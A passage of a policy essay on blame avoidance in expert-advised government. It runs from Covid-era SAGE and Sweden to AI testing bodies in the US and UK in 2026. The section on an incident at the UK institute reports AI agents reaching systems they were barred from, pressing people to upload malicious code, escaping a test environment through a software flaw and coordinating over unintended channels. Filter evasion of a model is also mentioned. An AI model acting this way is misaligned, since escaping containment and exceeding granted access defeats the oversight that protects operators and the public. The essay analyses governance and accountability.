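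Hallett thought that "following the science" might have contributed to the abuse of scientists by implying that they had dictated the policy. She was right to be cautious, because scientists can attract threats even when a government isn't using them to avoid blame. In the United States, Anthony Fauci needed a security detail while serving a president who openly contradicted him. Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports SAGE, told the Inquiry that publishing advice and minutes had also led to more abuse (openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*). Whitty favoured publishing the advice by default but worried about publishing the names.

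### The case for deferring to scientists

Several people who used the phrase defended it. Jason Leitch, the Scottish government's national clinical director, told Hallett that it was simply true. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said it did not place too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians considered the advice and then decided. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's first minister, called the idea "something of a comfort blanket for society", a way of assuring people that the government was acting rationally.

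Her point has some merit. A lockdown works only if people obey it, and people who distrust a prime minister may still trust a doctor. Deference can also restrain politicians. A promise to follow the science acts as a credible commitment because it makes it politically harder for a leader to promote an untested cure or dismiss the disease, as the presidents of the United States and Brazil both did in 2020.

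However, the commitment was too weak to stop ministers from introducing the restaurant subsidy without asking SAGE or from rejecting the circuit breaker. Leaders could also reassure people without handing responsibility to scientists. On 23 April 2020 Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, told the public that "the science will never be exact" and that her government would have to make careful judgements. Mark Drakeford in Wales preferred to say that science informed his decisions.

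### Sweden, where the agency really did lead

The phrase "following the science" overstated SAGE's power in Britain, but it would have been more accurate in Sweden. Swedish agencies are separate from the ministries, and the constitution forbids ministers to dictate how an agency applies the law in a particular case. The Public Health Agency set most of the country's strategy, which relied on voluntary advice and kept schools open for younger children. The agency's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of the strategy.

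The cabinet could still act and sometimes did, as when it limited public gatherings to 50 people in March 2020, but it mostly followed the agency. When a second wave arrived that December, the prime minister, Stefan Löfven, told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that many experts had not seen it coming. The remark shifted blame, but it was also accurate, since Tegnell had expected a milder autumn.

The Corona Commission, an independent inquiry appointed by the government, published its final report in February 2022. It judged the voluntary approach fundamentally right, but said Sweden should have taken stronger measures in the first weeks. It also criticised the government for depending too heavily on the Public Health Agency, whose director-general alone was ultimately responsible for its assessments. The Commission thought this an unsatisfactory way to make decisions in a serious crisis, and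 said the government should have taken the lead from the start.

The Commission thus held the government responsible for relying on the agency, even though it approved of most of the resulting strategy. The agency's independence had not excused ministers from forming their own view. However, a commission of experts writing two years later judges more strictly than most voters do.

### When several governments share the decision

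Politicians can also spread blame among governments. *Blame avoidance in hard times*, by Hinterleitner, Honegger and Sager, examines this in the pandemic's complex governance structures. When several levels of government share a task, each can say that another should have acted, a form of blame obfuscation.

In Switzerland, for example, the federal government handed the main responsibility for restrictions back to the 26 cantons in June 2020. When infections surged in October, many cantons hesitated to impose costly closures alone, and the federal government was slow to step in. A canton that closed its restaurants would have been blamed for a decision its neighbours were avoiding, and might also have had to pay for the closures.

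Northern Ireland had a similar problem within a single government, because rival parties share power and each department runs largely independently. Its divided cabinet introduced a four-week circuit breaker in October 2020 after advice that six were necessary.

But people can easily compare neighbouring governments. Wales began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, also later than its advisers had wanted, while Johnson was still resisting a national lockdown in England. Wales had acted on much the same science, so he could not easily say that the science ruled out such a measure. Pressure from this kind of comparison probably also helped the vaccine pauses of 2021 to spread. Divided responsibility probably protects politicians best when they all make the same decision.

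### Whether it protected the politicians

Researchers don't seem to have tested the effect of the phrase "following the science" in an experiment, for example by telling some voters that ministers followed scientific advice and others that ministers decided for themselves. Miller and Reeves found that accepting blame works better than deflecting it, which suggests indirectly that the phrase would not have helped ministers much. In 2020 polls, people in Scotland rated Sturgeon's handling of the pandemic far above Johnson's, and she was franker about her own role. But she was more popular there to begin with, so the comparison can't show that her frankness was the reason.

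Ministers may also have overestimated how much blame there was to avoid. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2021) compared people in 15 western European countries who happened to answer a survey just before their country locked down with those who answered just after. Lockdowns raised support for the party of the prime minister or president by about 4 per cent. In the p × s × B rule, B, the blame for ordering a lockdown, was therefore small or even negative in the spring of 2020, so ministers had little to gain by attributing the decision to SAGE.

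They could not have known this in advance, and the mood changed as the restrictions dragged on. By the autumn, Johnson faced angry members of his own party whether he locked down or not. The phrase did not save his reputation in the long run. He resigned in July 2022, after revelations about lockdown parties in Downing Street and his handling of a colleague's misconduct, neither of which he could attribute to SAGE. Three years later, the Inquiry held him responsible for the indecision of autumn 2020, largely because SAGE's minutes recorded its advice.

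## The United States: an AI testing centre without a voice of its own

A future inquiry into American AI policy would have less published material to draw on than the British inquiry had in SAGE's minutes. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the federal AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings. That year, control over testing the most powerful models also moved towards the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes.

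### One centre, three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute depended on agreements with companies, and two early ones gave it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for making the results public and did not cover every leading company. The institute also led a taskforce on national security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce included experts from the NSA and several departments.

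President Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI).

The centre has been an evaluator under all three names. Companies choose whether to let it test their models, and it cannot fine them or stop a release. The executive branch created it, so Lutnick could rename it and change its mission without a vote in Congress. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

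### A director for four days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. That month the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a *Washington Post* report.

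Officials objected to his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, had declared it a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department announced that Chris Fall would be director instead and praised his scientific leadership, in a statement quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Blame avoidance explains this change poorly. Officials could conveniently have blamed a former Anthropic employee if an Anthropic model had later caused harm, though they might also have feared criticism for hiring him.

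For a few weeks the centre seemed to be gaining influence. On 5 May Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. It later removed documents about its testing agreements, according to press reports that Representative Ro Khanna cited in a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

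The centre already had a potential rival in the Pentagon. A day before the announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed an order that gave the main role to neither the centre nor the Pentagon's civilian leadership. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process in three steps:

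1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials.
3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

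The order does not name the centre. The commerce secretary's only role is to be consulted, through NIST's director. The order also states that nothing in this process authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. Formally, then, the NSA became another evaluator, but it also decides which models qualify for testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. CISA might have provided some check, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes it as "in tatters" after the administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and provided no new money.

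The administration's stated aims were to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In the order itself, the administration also refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Officials were worried at the time that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside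 the government.

### Who switched off Fable 5

On 9 June, the day of the *Journal*'s report, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was for a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later, both were unavailable to everyone.

In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Cai and Haslett (2026) reconstruct the decision for Politico from unnamed officials' accounts. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get round Fable's filters. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with its discussions said the administration had asked for its feedback. On Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide how to respond.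 A White House official said they ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof".

Officials then spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. The government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, according to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, whose department oversees export controls. He forbade it to give any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no effective way to check users' nationality (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all customers.

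Lutnick's letter made the restriction legally binding, but the decision came from a group of senior officials that included Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles. The technical body they consulted was the NSA.

Officials gave more than one reason. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to cooperate, according to an earlier report by Fortune (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a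 transparent process set out in law. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for a similarly open process.

The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger had been slight, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If the company is right, the government made a delay error that lasted 18 days. But Anthropic has an interest in describing the danger as slight, and the government published no assessment to check that claim against.

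Fear of blame may have influenced the officials. Before Jassy's warning, they could have called an attack that used Fable unforeseeable. Afterwards, they would have had to explain why they ignored him. In the approval formula used earlier for medicines, the warning made a release error much worse for them without changing the consequences of a delay error. But the officials would have made the same decision if they sincerely believed the model was dangerous, and they accepted some blame by cutting off paying customers.

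### The centre as an explanation after the event

Members of Congress asked about the restriction in July, at a hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, said other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said another part of the department handled that work and named the centre, according to S&P Global (2026).

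The American case came closest to blame shifting when Kessler referred a question about a disputed decision to a technical body that had no power to make it. His answer implied that experts supported the decision. However, he may only have been describing how the department divides its work, and in the S&P Global report he does not say that the centre recommended the restriction.

The experts' view may have been quite different. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the original filters and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't prove that the researchers opposed the restriction, because a strong filter can still have a dangerous gap. The centre could have settled the question by publishing its results, but officials had stopped it from doing so a few weeks earlier, which also left it unable to correct officials who cited it.

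Members of both parties were uneasy. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to the government making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler replied to another member that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. That threat makes the process less voluntary than the order suggests.

### An absent director and an unpublished framework

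Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who had led NIST for less than a month, became acting director as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had still not done so in November.

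Other bodies were meanwhile taking on related work. The White House had introduced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for finding software weaknesses and managing access to some advanced models. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* notes that the centre was not listed among the participating agencies.

In August the White House finalised the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Lawmakers had already attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). That month the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework. The National Cyber Director's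 office then declined to hand over the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they complied.

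The Associated Press then reported that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The story relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, but said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

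### The NSA's secret reviews

Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the new force. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December), VandeHei (2026) writes that Clayton's oversight of the NSA almost certainly influenced the choice. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

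His main example concerns encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It isn't clear whether all the companies paused. The matter stayed secret for months, until early December, when the NSA publicly urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption.

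If VandeHei's account is right, the NSA's role now goes beyond the June order. The agency was supposed to test models that companies volunteered, and the order did not authorise compulsory approval before release. A company that agrees to delay a model at the government's request is not formally subject to licensing, but after the Fable episode, few companies would assume that they could refuse without consequences.

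### Why the findings disappeared

The administration left the centre without a permanent director, stopped its reports and drew its staff closer to the White House. Shifting blame to the centre would have required the opposite. In the imagined hospital attack, the minister could point to the institute because the public knew that its experts had examined the model. A politician who wanted to blame the centre in the same way would give it a well-known director and let it publish its verdicts, especially the reassuring ones.

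Blame avoidance can also take the form of hiding information that would create blame. Published findings are useful to a politician when they are reassuring and dangerous when they are not. Suppose that officials would receive 40 units of blame for an attack if the public never learned of any warning, 100 if the centre had published a warning beforehand, and 200 if journalists discovered that officials had hidden one. (These numbers are invented.) If *r* is the chance of discovery, hiding the warning brings expected blame of

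200*r* + 40(1 − *r*),

which is less than 100 only if *r* is below 0.375. An official who puts the chance at one in five expects 72 units and hides the warning. Former officials have already talked to reporters and a non-profit group has sued for documents, so one in five may be optimistic.

The publication halt fits this account in one respect. In July, after the halt, the centre and the UK's AI Security Institute published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Such a finding about a Chinese model does little harm to American officials, whereas a similar finding about an American model would raise the question of what they had done about it. But anyone could already download Kimi K3, so publishing the assessment probably helped attackers less than a report on a closed American model would have.

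Security is a good reason for much of the secrecy. A detailed report on how to get round a model's filters helps criminals, and one on progress towards breaking encryption could help China. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld their methods when they announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some encryption. Security is a weaker reason for hiding the framework, which sets out how companies and the government are supposed to deal with each other, or for removing documents about testing agreements that the department had announced to the press. The pause was also supposed to last only while the administration implemented the June order. The administration finalised the framework in August, but the centre had not resumed publishing by November.

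Rivalry between agencies explains who gained and who lost. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Cairncross's office had discussed another plan for testing in May, helped to stop the centre's reports in June and withheld the framework documents in the autumn. Rivalry explains less well why the office published so little, since an agency that had won control of the work would normally want to advertise it. There may also have been a good reason to give the work to another group. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the staff and skill to test the best models for dangerous cyber abilities, and a centre with $10 million a year could hardly compete.

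Deference to industry fits the language of the June order and the request for self-policing, but it fits much less well with the order that shut down Fable 5 or the NSA's decision to hold back models. The companies have not publicly asked for silence, either. OpenAI called for a stronger centre shortly before the publication halt, and Anthropic wanted open rules set by law. Companies may still find secrecy comfortable, since failing a secret test doesn't embarrass a model's developer.

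Two members of Congress challenged the halt without mentioning blame. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked that the centre keep its mission and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, such as those in which the centre had found security flaws.

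Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justifications for three reported actions: the ousting of Burns and Fall, the removal of documents about testing agreements, and the blocking of the centre's reports. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's 2025 AI plan, the centre was supposed to study this and, where appropriate, publish its findings. None of the four motives explains this omission well, because such findings would not embarrass American officials or companies and would give hackers little help. The centre may have lacked the people and leadership to do the work.

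The White House told the *Journal* that its AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". That may be accurate, but it is also how blame obfuscation usually sounds. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director, Commerce and the Super Intelligence Force all have some part in overseeing advanced models. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of them approved a given model, or whether any did.

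Security and rivalry seem the best explanations for moving the tests to the NSA. A wish to hide awkward information could plausibly explain more secrecy than security requires, but no official has admitted to it and no leaked document shows it. The NSA's secret reviews also have a drawback for anyone focused on credit, because Trump cannot publicly claim to have stopped a dangerous model while the reviews are secret.

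Secrecy hides both kinds of error. If the NSA holds back a useful model, the customers who would have benefited never learn that it existed. If it lets a harmful one through, the public may not learn that the agency had examined it. But secrecy would be less useful after a large attack, when Congress could demand the records. The administration would then struggle to present the centre as an independent body that had failed, because the centre's staff had been reporting to the White House. Blaming the companies that had promised to police themselves would be easier.

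## The United Kingdom: an AI institute that tests but cannot forbid

Britain's AI Security Institute still speaks publicly, which its American counterpart no longer does. In November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister in writing that AI might advance beyond human control, and his office published the letter the next day. But the institute is also an evaluator, like its counterpart, and cannot stop a release or make a company hand over a model.

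Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on a taskforce set up that spring with £100 million. After Labour won the 2024 election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The institute is part of a ministry and is not a separate legal entity. By 2025 it was receiving about £66 million a year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million in the latest Budget, but that money must also pay for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

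The institute publishes research, free testing software, reports on trends in AI and summaries of some of its tests. In May 2026, it reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It shares the more sensitive results privately with developers so they can fix weaknesses before release.

All of this depends on the companies' consent. At the Bletchley Park summit, leading developers agreed to submit new models for testing. Six months later, a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that refused, WiredGov reported. Access then improved, and by the end of 2024 the institute had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

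### Declining to call a model safe

When the government founded the institute, it said the institute was not a regulator. The institute also did not aim to designate any model as safe, according to an early account of its methods.

An invented example shows why this is accurate. Suppose that 10 in every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that the institute's tests detect it in 8 of those 10 and never raise a false alarm. The institute then finds nothing wrong with 92 models, 2 of which are dangerous. A clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 2/92, or about 2.2 per cent. That is useful, but anyone who called all 92 models safe would be wrong about two. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so the institute couldn't reliably estimate the remaining danger.

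The disclaimer also protects the institute from blame. If one of those two models later helps criminals shut down hospitals, the institute can point out that it never vouched for the model. If the institute issued certificates, passing a dangerous model would be close to a release error, and its staff would have the same reason as medicines reviewers to ask for one more test.

An evaluator that cared only about avoiding blame would keep its disclaimer as general as possible, while one that wanted to inform people accurately would specify what its testers had looked for, how long they had and how confident they were.

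The protection is probably weaker than it looks, though. The minister in the imagined hospital case can truthfully tell parliament that government experts examined the model, and few listeners will know what the experts declined to conclude. In Hill's experiment, legislators received less blame after delegating even when the agency was effectively powerless. This suggests that a disclaimer about the institute's powers may do little to shift blame back to the minister.

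### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November, Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. He expected to legislate within a year. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, says the government was drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

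The government had still not introduced that bill by early December 2026. In 2025 newspapers attributed the delay first to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration and later to a dispute over copyright. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, which called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

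Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a Commons committee in a letter on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At Labour's party conference that autumn he was more definite, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

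John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A bigger weakness in Narayan's argument is that it concerns only training in Britain. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models elsewhere, so a ban on training in Britain would not stop them releasing a dangerous model to British users.

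### An incident at the institute

On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did things their operators had not intended. The institute itself had reported at least one, as had OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents reached real computer systems they were not supposed to reach, and some tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. One agent escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for days through channels nobody had meant them to have.

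Narayan stressed that all of this happened during testing or development. Some operators had deliberately weakened safeguards to see what the models could do, and the institute had given its agents internet access by design. Some agents still believed they were in a simulation after reaching the real internet. He also wrote that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. Some of the advice on these measures came from the government's own National Cyber Security Centre, so he was admitting a failing at the institute as well as criticising the companies.

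After detecting its incident, the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It was now restricting internet access more tightly, monitoring its tests in real time and strengthening the barriers around them. Narayan also listed £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a team to respond to incidents involving agents. None of the measures he announced put a new legal duty on developers of frontier models.

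If ministers wanted the institute mainly as a scapegoat, this was a chance to blame it. Narayan instead described its mistake alongside those of two companies and explained what the institute had done to put things right. He may have been fair-minded, and he may also have seen that blaming part of his own government would bring the blame back to ministers.

Narayan wrote that how each agent went about its task "was decided by the agent alone". In the Zurich game, receivers punished players about a third less when a die produced the unfair split. Politicians and companies might likewise escape some blame by attributing harm to an AI agent's decisions, a possibility the older cases don't raise. Narayan did not draw this inference himself, and he went on to attribute the incidents to weak controls.

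The government also appointed the institute's vice-chair as an adviser to its AI Taskforce. Such an appointment gives ministers better advice, but makes it slightly harder for them to treat the institute as a separate body and blame it alone for a failure.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had received Narayan's letter, began an inquiry in October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns, then questioned four AI companies, and finally heard from the institute and senior officials. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party, so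 ministers could not easily dismiss the report as the opposition's work.

The committee praised the institute but wrote plainly that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, it pointed out, does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in the British system:

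1. No definition of acceptable harm or of the level of risk that should trigger action.
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
4. Too few controls on training, on containment and on companies' own use of models before release.
5. No requirement to show evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
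8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Inadequate liability and redress for people who suffer harm.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The seventh gap is the one in the imagined hospital case, where neither the institute nor the minister could have kept the model off the market. The eighth gap matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A power to stop a model does little once thousands of people have copies, so a government would have to exercise it before release, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

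The first gap has received less attention, but it may matter more for blame. A regulator with the power to stop models but no definition of acceptable risk would be in the position of the Federal Reserve before it had a numerical inflation target. Politicians could criticise the regulator for stopping a model or for letting it through, whichever turned out badly. If Parliament defined acceptable risk, it would share the blame for a threshold that proved too high.

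The committee thinks that no single measure is enough and that Britain may need five together: targeted laws and regulation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for using models to do harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants to protect companies' cooperation and skilled staff, which it thinks have made the institute's work possible. It also insists that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Sweden's COVID-19 commission reached a similar view of the Swedish government's reliance on a public health agency. If ministers accepted this principle, they would find it harder to blame a technical body for a level of risk they had chosen themselves.

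### The letter to the prime minister

Eleven days after the report, the institute's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a further warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

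The directors gave a judgement and a level of confidence, which SAGE's minutes often lacked. They also went well beyond reporting test results. Such a warning protects an evaluator better than a disclaimer does, because if a disaster happens, the institute can show that it told the prime minister.

Burnham responded in public on 30 November. He read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and asked the institute to publish it. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows him setting out four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good. He plans to pursue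 these through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, and will lead a new cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham published the letter even though a public warning makes any later attack harder to excuse. A prime minister who thought only about blame would probably have kept it private, but the letter supported Burnham's plans for the G20, for which he could hope to claim credit. He also credited Sunak, a former leader of the rival party, with founding the institute, which Burnham called "a global asset".

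The hearing came days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The attack forced services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. It was the closest real case so far to the imagined hospital attack. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and did not suggest that the institute should have prevented the attack. But nobody had publicly identified the AI tools involved, so it was too early to ask whether the institute had tested them.

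His principles filled few of the committee's gaps. They cover transparency and independent checks, which Byrne welcomed, but they give nobody the power to stop a model. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws". Downing Street worded the first principle as "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", without specifying whether "we" means the developer, the institute, a minister or the G20.

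The following weekend, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a national law as the answer. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*), and he rejected compulsory outside testing before release (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). Less than a week earlier, Burnham had called for independent checks, which is compatible with Reynolds's position only if the checks remain voluntary.

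Reynolds prefers to rely on existing regulators, each responsible for AI in its own sector. This suits AI that recommends loans or reads X-rays, because a regulator who knows the sector can judge the harm, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, since one release can affect hospitals, banks and power stations at once. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections. Such fragmentation makes it easier to obscure who is to blame after a failure, whether or not anyone intended it.

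### Cover for ministers or the price of access

Ministers cite the institute when MPs ask what they are doing about AI. Narayan did so in September, and Burnham offered its expertise to the companies in November. Critics can argue that an institute without powers lets ministers point to action while nobody answers for a release. In principle the company does answer for it, because it made the decision and people it harms may be able to sue, although the committee thinks the law on this is inadequate. Ministers answer for having delayed the bill. But nobody in Britain has to justify a release before it happens.

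The argument for keeping the institute out of regulation is that regulatory powers could discourage companies from volunteering information. An engineer who knows where a model is weak can save testers weeks of searching, but may say less to someone who could use the information to fine the company. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation but also to close the gaps in legal powers. A government could try to do both by giving the powers to a separate regulator. Companies would still want to know whether the institute would pass on what they told it, and how well the separation worked would depend on its design.

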